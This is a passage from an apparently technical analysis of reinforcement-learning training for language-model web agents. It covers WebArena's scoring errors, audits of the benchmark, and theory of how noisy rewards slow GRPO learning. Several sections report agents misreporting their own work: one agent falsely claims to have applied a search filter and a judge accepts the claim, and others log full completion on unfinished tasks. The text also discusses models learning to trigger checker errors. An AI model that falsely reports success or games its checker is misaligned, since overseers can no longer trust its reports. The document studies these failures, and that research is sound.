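| Test tasks | 50 | 400 | 100 | 90 | 200 |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model. WebArena had half the learning rate of the other environments, half as many attempts to compare on each task, and about half as many steps as SciWorld. These choices may have been reasonable, since browsers are slow and a lower learning rate can prevent a collapse, but their effect can't be separated from that of the environment.

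Slow learning seems to be part of the cause. The WebArena training reward rose only from roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so the agent was still failing most of the tasks it practised on. Poor transfer from the 372 training tasks to new ones therefore can't be the only cause.

The choice of tasks also matters. To run many attempts in parallel, Xi and colleagues left out WebArena's "Content & Config" category, in which the agent adds, edits or deletes something on a site. That left tasks about finding information and reaching the right page, and removed many of the tasks where a verifier can check for a definite change in the site's database. The exclusion may not have been complete, because the example of subscribing to a forum post changes the site.

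### Fifty test tasks are very few

After ScalingInter-RL, the 7B model solved 13 of the 50 WebArena test tasks, or 26%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 16% to 40%. The 22% score with GRPO is only two tasks lower.

The untrained model's score of 9.76% also seems to cover only 41 of the 50 runs. No whole number of successes out of 50 gives that score, but 4 out of 41 does. The scores for individual sites fit this total, with successes on 2 of 14 shopping tasks, 1 of 15 on the content manager, 0 of 6 on the map, and 1 of 6 on the forum and code-hosting sites. The trained models' scores fit totals of 15, 15, 10 and 10. The nine missing runs may have crashed, although Xi and colleagues don't mention this. If all nine had counted as failures, the baseline would have been 8% and the GRPO gain 14 points instead of 12.2.

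The 95% interval for the 7B model's GRPO gain on WebArena runs from about −4 to +27 points, treating the tests before and after training as independent samples and taking 4 out of 41 as the baseline. BabyAI's gain of 25.6 points falls inside that range. The gains on TextCraft and SciWorld lie far outside it, so chance in the choice of test tasks doesn't explain why they differ from WebArena's. The interval doesn't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training. Other projects have achieved larger gains on WebArena-Lite, so the 12-point gain here is not a ceiling for web agents.

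Four of the seven extra tasks that the 7B model solved after GRPO were on the content manager, where it went from 1 success to 5 out of 15. OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model, solved 8 of the 10 forum and code-hosting tasks but none of the 15 on the content manager. It may have handled that interface badly or phrased its answers in a way the verifier rejected. Someone would have to read the attempts to find out.

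### How many groups had anything to teach?

Rare success is an obvious rival to verifier error as an explanation for the gap, since GRPO learns only from mixed groups, which contain at least one success and one failure. The scores give an estimate of how common these were. For G independent attempts with success probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

For the untrained 7B model on WebArena, p is 0.0976 and G is 4. The chance that all four attempts fail is 0.9024⁴ = 0.663, and the chance that all four succeed is negligible, which leaves about 34%. On SciWorld, p is 0.015 and G is 8, so all eight attempts fail with probability 0.985⁸ = 0.886, leaving about 11%. The same calculation for every environment gives:

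| Environment | 7B: mixed groups at the start | 7B: GRPO uplift | 3B: mixed groups at the start | 3B: GRPO uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 34% | 12.2 | 34% | 8.0 |
| Search | 81% | 15.3 | 69% | 12.3 |
| TextCraft | 99% | 47.0 | 70% | 61.0 |
| BabyAI | 96% | 25.6 | 99% | 41.1 |
| SciWorld | 11% | 49.0 | 8% | 21.5 |

This assumes that all tasks in an environment are equally hard for the model, and that the training tasks are about as hard as the test tasks. The first assumption is certainly false. For a given average success rate, uneven difficulty can only reduce the share of mixed groups, because a task the model always fails never produces one. The percentages are therefore upper estimates.

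In the 7B results, the four environments other than SciWorld rank in the same order by uplift as by share of mixed groups. Those four alone would support rare success as the explanation, but SciWorld doesn't fit the pattern.

SciWorld is an exception to this pattern, since it started with the fewest mixed groups and gained the most. A low starting share evidently doesn't prevent large gains if training can get going, because each improvement produces more mixed groups. Once the success rate reaches 10%, 57% of groups of eight are mixed. SciWorld's longer run gave this process more time.

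Successes on SciWorld may also have been rare but possible. If every task had a 1.5% chance of success per attempt, 64 attempts would produce at least one success on 62% of tasks. The paper's first version reports that with 64 attempts per task, the trained model's lead over the untrained one on SciWorld was only 7.05%. If that means percentage points, the untrained model could already solve most of what the trained model could, though very rarely. This is the paper's best support for the idea that exploration could find successful paths in SciWorld, but it doesn't show how accurate the verifier was.

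Rare success doesn't explain the gap between search and TextCraft either. The untrained 3B model solved 13.5% of the search tasks and 14% of the TextCraft tasks, and training used the same group size and learning rate for both. The estimated share of mixed groups was also similar, at 55% for search and 49% for TextCraft. These estimates allow for uneven difficulty by treating each search dataset and each crafting depth separately. Yet the model gained 12 points on search and 61 on TextCraft.

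Wrongly rejected answers, irrelevant search results, and the training limit of 5 turns on search, compared with 30 on TextCraft, could each explain part of that difference. A simpler explanation may be that crafting tasks reuse the same few skills, so practice on one recipe helps with the next, whereas each search question depends on different facts.

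## How often is the WebArena score wrong?

Human reviewers checked a strong model's attempts on WebArena-Lite and found that the automatic checker had marked about one in five successful attempts as failures. They did not look for failed attempts that it had marked as successes. WebArena's scoring rules can produce both errors, and which is more likely depends on the task.

### How the checks work

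*WebArena* fills in the blanks in 241 templates to make 812 tasks, and each task has its own check. Some compare the agent's answer with a reference, some check the address of the page it reached, and others run a small program that inspects the site.

The strictest comparison requires the agent's answer to be identical to the reference. One task asks which customer has the most cancellations, and the reference is "Samantha Jones". An agent that answers "The customer is Samantha Jones" has done the task but gets 0 under the published rule.

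A looser rule only requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer. One task scored this way gives a phone number and asks for the customer's name and email address. An agent that can't tell which customer has that number could copy out the whole customer list and pass. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a web agent, counts 176 tasks that use this rule and only 45 that require an identical answer.

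When answers can take many forms, GPT-4 judges whether the agent's answer means the same as the reference. For a comparison of two travel times, the references are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". GPT-4 replies "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" earns the reward, so "about three hours on foot" might or might not be rewarded. WebArena's developers agreed with GPT-4's grading on 39 of 40 examples. GPT-4 also made no mistakes on 1,800 generated dates and durations, but those formats account for only 49 of the 82 tasks it grades.

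Address checks apply to tasks such as "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" (merge requests are proposed code changes on GitLab, a code-hosting site). The agent must finish at the address of the merge-request list filtered by the user's name. If it reaches the same list with a sorting option added to the address, a literal comparison fails.

An address check can also pass a failed attempt when the user wanted information from the page. *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's corrected release of the benchmark, gives the example of an agent that reaches the right page but never retrieves the data. The original check passes this attempt because it tests only which page the agent reached.

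The task "Post to ask 'whether I need a car in NYC'" uses the third kind of check. A program finds the latest post, then tests whether its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". A post in the right forum therefore fails if it reads "Do I need a car in New York?" but passes if it reads "Nobody needs a car in NYC", although that isn't a question.

Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and their expected answer is "N/A". The published success rates imply that there are 36 of these. An agent that answered "N/A" to every task without opening a page would score 4.4%, close to the 5.05% of the weakest model in the original experiments. Models easily fall into this behaviour. When GPT-4 was instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

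### What WebArena-Lite leaves out

The VisualAgentBench project introduced WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 of WebArena's 812 tasks that takes fewer resources to test on repeatedly. *WebATLAS* also credits it with better quality control, citing the fact that people completed only 78% of the original tasks as evidence that many of them are impossible.

The human score is weak evidence of scoring errors. It comes from five computer science students who attempted 170 tasks, and WebArena's developers attributed the failures to the students' mistakes. In half of the failures, the student misread the request, gave an incomplete answer or left the task unfinished, and in the rest, the student strayed further from the task.

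*WebChoreArena* (2025) provides better evidence of faulty tasks. It excluded the map tasks, leaving 684, and reviewed 229 that agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. It found annotation errors, including ambiguous descriptions, in 75 tasks and evaluation problems in 59. These 134 tasks are about 20% of the 684, so the paper estimates that scores will stall around 80%. *Surfer 2* separately corrected the labels of 71 tasks, some of which may be among the 134.

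Reviewing tasks that every agent failed is a good way to find checks that nobody can satisfy, which only waste computing time in GRPO. This kind of review is less likely to find checks that reject only certain phrasings of a correct answer, and it can't find checks that accept wrong results.

A ceiling near 80% also can't explain why the 7B model that Xi and colleagues trained reached only 22% with GRPO. The model still failed most of the valid tasks, so something else limited its score.

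### Rejected successes on WebArena-Lite

The 165 selected tasks still had checking errors. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 once on every task in each of four settings, then reviewed the attempts that the checker had rejected. The agent kept a running record of verified facts, obstacles and next steps in all four settings. In two, it also received a written guide to the relevant procedure for most tasks.

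The reviewers relied first on the state of the site and then on screenshots. They did not count an attempt as a success on the strength of the agent's own record. The last two columns of this table follow from their counts:

| Setting | Accepted by the checker | Successes after review | Share of successes rejected | Share of rejections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide, 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 15.5% | 7.8% |
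| Guide, 15 actions | 49 | 61 | 19.7% | 10.3% |
| No guide, 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 24.6% | 11.5% |
| Guide, 25 actions | 51 | 63 | 19.0% | 10.5% |

Across the four settings, the checker rejected 47 of 239 successes. Its recall was about 80%, assuming every attempt it accepted really succeeded. Correcting the mistaken rejections raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

Some of these cases are debatable. In one task, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It worked out roughly 3 hours 24 minutes but wrote its final action in an invalid format. Gan and colleagues present this as correct browsing that the evaluation failed to detect, though a user might reasonably object that they never received an answer.

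The error rate also changed between settings. Without the guide, raising the limit from 15 actions to 25 lowered the recorded successes from 49 to 43, but after review the totals were 57 and 58. Gan and colleagues caution against comparing the two limits directly, but nearly all of the apparent decline came from extra rejections of successful attempts. A change in the error rate could also account for much of a measured gain.

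In the best setting, 102 of the 114 rejected attempts had actually failed. The agent scrolled up and down without finding new information in 32 of them, ran out of actions before reaching the right page or state in 13, and answered too early in another 13. Nine more involved invalid actions, and eight involved unfinished forms or edits.

These figures allow a rough correction to the comparison between environments. Suppose the checker also rejected a fifth of the successes of the 7B model that Xi and colleagues trained, both before and after training. The model's true success rates on WebArena would be 12.2% before training and 27.5% after, a gain of 15.3 points instead of the measured 12.2. On TextCraft, the same model gained 47 points. For the true WebArena gain to be that large, the checker would have had to reject about three quarters of the successes.

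This correction covers only the measurement at the end. Wrong rewards during training could also have reduced what the model learned.

### Another web benchmark has cleaner checks

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. The web attempts came from AgentRewardBench, a 2025 project that compares automatic verdicts with expert judgement. Two language models labelled every attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

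| Benchmark | What the check reads | Failures reviewed | Wrongly rejected successes | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answer, address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Answer, address, page state and images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow's business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
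| OSWorld | Final state of a desktop computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |

In one of its wrong verdicts, WebArena failed an agent that had correctly listed which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. Dong and colleagues attribute WebArena's errors to answer matching.

WorkArena tasks also take place in a browser, but their checks use records and fields in the software. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in WorkArena. If it had the same error rate as WebArena, the chance of all five errors being in WebArena would be only about 2%. Web navigation can evidently have a reliable reward. But reading the final state isn't always enough, since OSWorld's checks missed valid alternative solutions in 14% of the reviewed failures.

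WebArena's 5 out of 23 is 22% of rejections, compared with 10% across Gan and colleagues' four settings. But the WebArena sample is so small that its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 42%, and the agents were different, so the comparison can't show whether WebArena-Lite has cleaner checks than the full benchmark.

The share of rejections that are wrong also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a checker rejects 20% of successes and makes no other mistakes, about 2% of its rejections will be wrong for an agent that succeeds on one task in ten, and about 17% for an agent that succeeds on half. A small sample of a weak agent's rejected attempts could therefore contain almost no wrong rejections, even though the checker rejects a fifth of the agent's successes.

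### Repairing the checks

*WebArena Verified*, a 2025 paper by El Hattami and colleagues, describes a review of all 812 tasks. The researchers clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired checks that didn't fit their tasks. They also stopped relying on GPT-4's judgement and on searches for a piece of text within the answer, and used fixed comparisons instead. For tasks that change a site, the new checks verify the change in the site's stored data.

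In one task, the agent must find the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. It returns a structured answer with the type of action it took (retrieving, changing or navigating), whether it succeeded, and the data it found. The checker converts month names to a standard form, so "Jan" and "January" count as equal, then compares the data with the reference. It can also check a record of the traffic between the browser and the site. Because these records are stored, researchers can rescore old attempts without running the websites again.

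The new checks reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent that El Hattami and colleagues evaluated. But with the structured format, an agent can find the right data and still fail because it names the wrong type of operation. ServiceNow says that modern language models rarely have trouble producing valid structured answers, but the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in training experiments may have trouble more often.

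The benchmark also has a "Hard" subset, which has 137 tasks according to the paper but 258 according to ServiceNow's project site. Two scores on this subset may therefore cover different tasks.

### Do wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances?

The WebArena score probably underreports success on ordinary attempts. But Gan and colleagues and Dong and colleagues reviewed only attempts that the checkers had rejected, so they could not have found any wrong acceptances. According to Gan and colleagues, AgentRewardBench also found that rule-based checks can underreport successful attempts.

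The evidence for wrong acceptances is less precise. In preliminary tests for *Environment Maps* (2026), custom checks like those in the original WebArena passed some attempts despite formatting errors and facts the agent had made up. *Surfer 2* replaced the original scoring with language-model judges, partly because checking only that an answer contained the reference text was too lenient. Its developers were scoring their own agent, so they had a stronger incentive to notice unfair rejections than undeserved passes.

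By Gan and colleagues' counts, the checker accepted 192 attempts across the four settings. About a quarter of those would have to be failures for wrong acceptances to offset the 47 wrong rejections. That rate seems high for a model that isn't trying to exploit the check, but the lenient rule applies to enough tasks that only a review of accepted attempts could rule it out.

A language-model judge would avoid many rejections over wording, but it would reward unfinished work if it trusted the agent's record of its progress. In seven of the 102 genuine failures in the best setting, the agent had recorded 100% completion in its memory. In another attempt, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report and recorded substantial progress, but never ran the report.

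### Failures of the environment

WebArena hosts its own sites, so it avoids much of the noise of the live web, such as CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated visitors) and unexpected content changes. But it has to restore each site after an agent changes it. A full reset takes between a few seconds and a minute, and the WebArena paper notes that tasks that only look something up don't need one.

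*Surfer 2* warns that changes left by earlier runs can affect later tasks. Gan and colleagues reset the sites before each evaluation and still found at least one task that the preceding attempt may have affected.

Suppose an agent subscribes to a forum post and the site isn't reset afterward. The same button also cancels the subscription, so the next agent to try the task clicks it, unsubscribes the user, and gets 0, while an agent that did nothing would get 1. The check reads the site correctly in both cases. Rollouts in a GRPO group could interfere with one another in the same way if they shared a copy of the site. Xi and colleagues avoided much of this risk by leaving out WebArena's "Content & Config" tasks.

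Missing data can make a task impossible to run. *Web$hell* (2026) evaluated only 789 of the 812 tasks because the researchers could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 required. They also had to drop questions from WebWalkerQA, a separate benchmark of live websites, when the reference pages had become inaccessible or no longer contained the answer.

Live sites can also block an agent partway through. Dong and colleagues found five broken tasks on AssistantBench, all caused by faults in the environment or the task, not by mistakes in comparing answers. In one attempt to find a place to eat, the agent got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit of another benchmark that uses live sites, found that ambiguous tasks and differences in how researchers ran them made results hard to compare.

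Agents can learn to cope with some of these faults. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues simulated common website failures on WebArena and two other benchmarks, which significantly lowered success rates. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of recovery from such failures, and its error recovery rate rose by 88.9% relative to its starting value. Retrying may get past a page that failed to load, but it won't help when the checker rejects a correct answer.

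### When a model learns from the check

As with other checkers, WebArena's error rates could shift once a model trains on its verdicts. Wrong rejections could become less common, because a model that gets 0 for "The customer is Samantha Jones" and 1 for "Samantha Jones" can learn to give only the name. If the model's true success rate stayed at 30% while the checker's recall rose from 75% to 95%, the measured score would rise six points, from 22.5% to 28.5%, although the model had become no better at using websites.

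Wrong acceptances, however, could become more common. If long answers sometimes contain the reference by accident, training will reward them and produce more of them. It will do the same for "N/A" answers on tasks the model finds hard, if those are sometimes wrongly accepted. An audit of GPT-5.5's attempts tells us little about how often a small model would find these shortcuts after hundreds of training steps. To measure that, reviewers would have to label accepted and rejected attempts from several points in the same training run.

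## What does a wrong reward do to learning in theory?

If a verifier's errors are random and it accepts successes more often than failures, the theory predicts that wrong rewards slow learning without lowering the performance the model eventually reaches. With a checker as inaccurate as WebArena's, a weak model would need roughly 2 to 2.5 times as many training steps. This prediction can fail if training stops early, if a strong penalty holds the model near its starting point, or if the model learns to trigger the errors.

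### Why the learning signal shrinks

Let a be the verifier's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. A failed attempt then receives an average reward of a, and a successful one receives 1 − b. If r is the true reward, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, one formula covers both:

expected observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. If a share s of the attempts truly succeed, the mean observed reward in a large group is a + (1 − a − b) × s. Subtracting this from the expected rewards leaves:

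- (1 − a − b) × (1 − s) for a success
- −(1 − a − b) × s for a failure

The standalone a cancels because it raises every expected reward and the mean by the same amount. A perfect verifier would give 1 − s and −s, so the errors multiply both values by 1 − a − b, which is the Youden index, J.

For example, if a is 10%, b is 20% and s is 25%, J is 0.7. A success gets an average of 0.525 instead of 0.75, and a failure gets −0.175 instead of −0.25. Some individual failures are still reinforced, but over many rollouts the correct updates outweigh these errors. If the verifier accepts everything, J is 0 and there is no learning signal.

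### What division by the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the errors change too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the errors multiply the GRPO update by

J × σ / σ̃

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, √(s(1 − s)), and σ̃ is that of the observed rewards. To get σ̃, replace s with the mean observed reward, a + Js. The factor is exactly J only for methods that skip the division, such as a variant called Dr. GRPO.

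The GRPO factor equals the correlation between the true and observed rewards, and it depends on which kind of error the verifier makes. The table compares two verifiers with J = 0.5:

| True success rate | Rejects half of successes, accepts no failures | Accepts half of failures, rejects no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.69 |

At a 10% success rate, the lenient verifier rewards 55% of attempts, most of them failures. The strict verifier rewards only 5%, but all of these are successes, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies their rewards. False positives therefore do more harm early in training, when successes are rare, and false negatives do more harm later. These values assume large groups. In a group of four or eight, the standard deviation varies a lot from one group to the next.

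### The "Rate or Fate?" model

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when training repeats this update many times. They treat each task as a choice between right and wrong behaviour and track w, the share of attempts that are wrong (so w = 1 − s). Their equation for the change in w over time comes from three steps:

1. The average advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ̃.
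2. The update changes the model's internal score for wrong behaviour in proportion to this gap times w(1 − w), which is small when nearly all attempts are alike.
3. Converting the score into a probability contributes another w(1 − w), because a probability near 0% or 100% barely moves when the score changes.

With η as the learning rate, this gives

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ̃) × w²(1 − w)²

Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J determines the direction:

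- If J is above 0, wrong behaviour shrinks towards zero and the model learns.
- If J is 0, there is no systematic change, and the model only drifts at random.
- If J is below 0, wrong behaviour grows until it takes over.

For any J above 0, noisy and clean training approach the same endpoint at different speeds. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. This is a rule of thumb, and by the factors in the table above, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.3, depending on the success rate and the type of error.

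The slowdown also grows towards the end if the verifier ever rejects a success. Without these false negatives, the remaining error eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, so ten times as many steps cut it to a hundredth. If there are any, it falls in proportion to 1/t, so the same reduction takes a hundred times as many steps.

The equation also predicts that learning is slow when success is rare. With a perfect verifier, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts improves 4.6 times more slowly than one that succeeds on half, and at 1% it improves 127 times more slowly. At exactly 0% it never improves. A low starting success rate can therefore slow learning more than a mediocre verifier does.

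In a fuller version of the model, with several right and several wrong ways to do a task, learning is slower when the attempts are spread over many of them. All else being equal, learning starts out 3.3 times slower on a task with two equally likely right ways and ten equally likely wrong ones than on a task with one right way and one wrong way. An agent can fail a web task in many ways, so this effect could slow web training even with a perfect checker.

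### What the model assumes

The model's central assumption is that reward errors depend only on whether an attempt succeeded. It also assumes unlimited training, small updates and at least some initial success. It describes average behaviour, but real groups add random fluctuations that shrink with the square root of the group size. These fluctuations would be about 1.4 times larger with the four rollouts per task that Xi and colleagues used on WebArena than with the eight they used elsewhere.

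J can also vary from task to task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of flawed tests for programming problems, points out that existing theories average over tasks. It instead measures where a test suite's false positives occur. Suppose J is 0.9 on nine tenths of the tasks and −0.2 on the rest. The average is still high, at 0.79, but the equation predicts that training will make the model worse on the tasks where J is negative.

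### The J of a web checker

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares automatic checkers with expert labels on 1,302 web rollouts. It reports each checker's recall and its precision, the share of accepted rollouts that truly succeeded. The false-negative rate is 1 − recall. Calculating the false-positive rate requires precision, recall and the share of all rollouts that truly succeeded.

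Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts and 250 succeed. Across the five benchmarks in the study, the official rule-based checks had a recall of 55.9%, so they would accept 140 of the successes. Their precision was 83.8%, so those 140 would make up 83.8% of all accepted attempts, which implies 167 acceptances in total. The other 27 are failures, out of 750, for a false-positive rate of 3.6%. In general:

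a = recall × s × (1/precision − 1) / (1 − s)

The table applies this formula to the rules and to an LLM judge based on GPT-4o. The 25% share is close to the overall success rate in the experts' labels. On WebArena alone, the experts judged 38.4% of attempts successful.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | s | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, five benchmarks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 25% | 3.6% | 44.1% | 0.52 |
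| GPT-4o judge, five benchmarks | 69.8% | 83.1% | 25% | 12.0% | 16.9% | 0.71 |
| Rules, WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% | 38.4% | 8.9% | 46.2% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o judge, WebArena | 70.2% | 89.1% | 38.4% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.66 |

Some of these apparent errors may be the experts' mistakes. When a second expert labelled one agent's WebArena attempts, the two experts agreed on whether they had succeeded 89.3% of the time. The rules' recall on WebArena is also well below the roughly 80% found for GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, so J may be higher for that agent on those tasks.

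J is well above 0 in every row, so the theory predicts learning. Without division by the standard deviation, the five-benchmark figures imply that training takes 1.9 times as many steps with the rules as with a perfect verifier, and 1.4 times as many with the judge. With the division, as in GRPO, the ratios are 1.6 and 1.5 at a 25% success rate. The judge's higher J helps little under GRPO because the judge also produces more false positives.

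The 7B model that Xi and colleagues trained on WebArena started at about 10% success. If the rules' error rates on WebArena also applied to this model, the GRPO factor would be 0.39 at the start and 0.49 once the model reached 30%. The 300 training steps would then produce about as much learning as 120 to 150 steps with a perfect checker. This loss is serious, but in this theory two to three times as much training would make up for it.

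The theory also predicts that the model would eventually solve every task on which it sometimes succeeds. But a model that solved every task would still score only 54% if the checker kept rejecting 46% of successes.

### Where the prediction stops

Training budgets are limited, so slower learning usually means a lower final score. Rad and colleagues stopped their runs after 1,410 steps and do not say where the scores would have ended up.

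Many training setups also penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, using a measure of the difference between two probability distributions called the KL divergence. The model settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. Verifier errors weaken only the reward's pull, so the balance point moves closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final success rate is then strictly lower than with clean rewards. In their idealised model, the final success rate s* satisfies

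s*/(1 − s*) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × exp( J / (βσ̃) )

where s₀ is the starting success rate, β is the strength of the penalty, and σ̃ is calculated at s*.

The size of this loss depends on β. With a starting success rate of 25% and the five-benchmark error rates for the rules, the model ends at about 74% when β = 0.5, compared with nearly 100% under clean rewards. When β = 0.1, it ends above 99.9% with either noisy or clean rewards. The proof therefore doesn't show that random errors always cause a noticeable loss, even with a penalty. A penalty can also help when J is below 0, because it keeps the model from collapsing completely.

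Errors that the model can learn to trigger are a more serious problem. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to accept any failed attempt in which the agent claims to have applied the right search filter. If 2% of failures initially contain this claim, J is 0.98. Training rewards these failures as much as real successes, so the claim can spread. J falls to 0.5 when half of the failures contain it, and to 0 when all of them do. The equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but it doesn't predict how the error rates will change.

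Lù and colleagues found real errors of this kind. In one task, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the attempt. So the judge isn't a safer reward than the rules just because its J is higher.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) report from controlled arithmetic experiments that systematic false negatives act much like random noise, while systematic false positives can cause anything from a plateau to a collapse. According to Gupta and Joshi, the "Rate or Fate?" model still has no equivalent for false positives that the model being trained can exploit under GRPO.

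### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the training procedure can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction solves the first formula in this section for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

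With the rules' error rates on the five benchmarks, an acceptance counts as 1.84 and a rejection as −0.07. These values average to 1 over successful attempts and 0 over failed ones. The method requires both error rates and a J above 0. A small J magnifies chance variation. At J = 0.1, the difference between an acceptance and a rejection is ten times its usual size.

Applying this correction before GRPO's normalisation has no effect. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and normalisation undoes both changes by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update. El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

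The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives each accepted attempt a weight of b and each rejected attempt a weight of b − 1. The average weight for a true success is then

(1 − b) × b + b × (b − 1) = 0

and for a true failure it is

a × b + (1 − a) × (b − 1) = −J

On average, training makes failures less likely and doesn't directly change the probability of successes. But since the probabilities must add up to 1, successes become more likely as a result. The average update points in the same direction as with clean rewards, and computing it doesn't require dividing by a small J.

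To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small LLM verifier. If the rules accept 100 answers and the LLM overturns 4 rejections in a 10% sample, the estimate is 40 wrong rejections, so b is about 40/140 = 29%. This assumes every accepted answer is correct, which is reasonable in mathematics but not on WebArena, where about a fifth of the accepted attempts were failures.

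The second verifier's mistakes would also matter more on the web. If the GPT-4o judge reviewed all of the rules' rejections in the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, and its errors were independent of the rules' errors, it would reverse the rejections of about 92 correct answers and 87 failures. Nearly half of the reversals would be wrong, and the estimate of b would be 52% instead of 44%.

In mathematics, the forward correction with estimated error rates beat plain rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average across six test sets, for each of four models. Cai and colleagues also tested artificial errors that broke their assumption of constant error rates. The verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. The model averaged 20.3% before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training, compared with 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9%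 with the forward correction.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate both rates from labelled examples and calculate how many they need. By their formula, estimating J to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 800 successes and 800 failures when J is 0.52. The number scales with 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. The bound is conservative, and fewer labels may be enough in practice, but gold labels for web rollouts are expensive.

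Their results also show how much chance can affect such comparisons. With one learned reward model, GRPO scored 76.5% on school arithmetic without correction, 79.1% with the full correction, and 72.8% with corrected rewards but the usual normalisation. They take the last score as evidence that correcting the rewards alone is harmful, but by their own algebra that run should make the same updates as uncorrected GRPO. Unless the implementations differed in some other way, the 3.7-point gap between those two runs is chance variation, and it is larger than the 2.6-point gain from the full correction.

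With a single pair of error rates, the correction for Dr. GRPO just divides every advantage by J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty but can't identify which verdicts were wrong, so an uncorrected run with a weaker penalty and a higher learning rate might do as well.

Neither correction solves systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong reference answers that matched the model's mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. They found no tests of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to exploit.

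## What happens when only the reward is made noisier?

In experiments that keep the model and the tasks fixed, random errors in the reward usually lower accuracy by a few points, even when 30% of the rewards are wrong. Errors that the model can learn to trigger do far more damage and can destroy abilities it had before training. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short problems in mathematics and code.

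### Reversing verdicts at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned it and right answers didn't. The average Youden index, J, was only 0.2, but the model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. When they reversed the reward on half the questions, making J 0, the model failed to learn.

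This tolerance depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% reversals, although the theory predicts only slower learning when J is 0.4.

Noise tolerance may also depend on the benchmark. When Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and rewarded only stock phrases typical of careful reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B still scored over 70%. If a reward that ignores correctness can produce nearly the whole gain, adding errors to the correctness check can't remove much of it. The 72% is therefore weaker evidence of noise tolerance than it seems.

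Code is a better setting for this question because running a program against unit tests provides a nearly clean baseline. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and evaluated it on 90 others with the correct tests. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that the program passed. To add noise, they used a set probability of reversing every test result for all the attempts in a group, and drew again each time the problem came up.

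The untrained model scored 0.487. After clean training, it averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average stayed within 1 point of that. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% noise, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%.

These are averages over three to six runs per setting, and the uncertainty is larger than most of the differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites the experiment as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise with little loss, but the current version of the paper says its estimates don't establish a general threshold.

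A small check on graduate-level science questions gave similar results. Qwen3 8B went from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with 30% noise. Each setting had one run, and the scores are the best reached during training.

### Why reversing a whole group is mild

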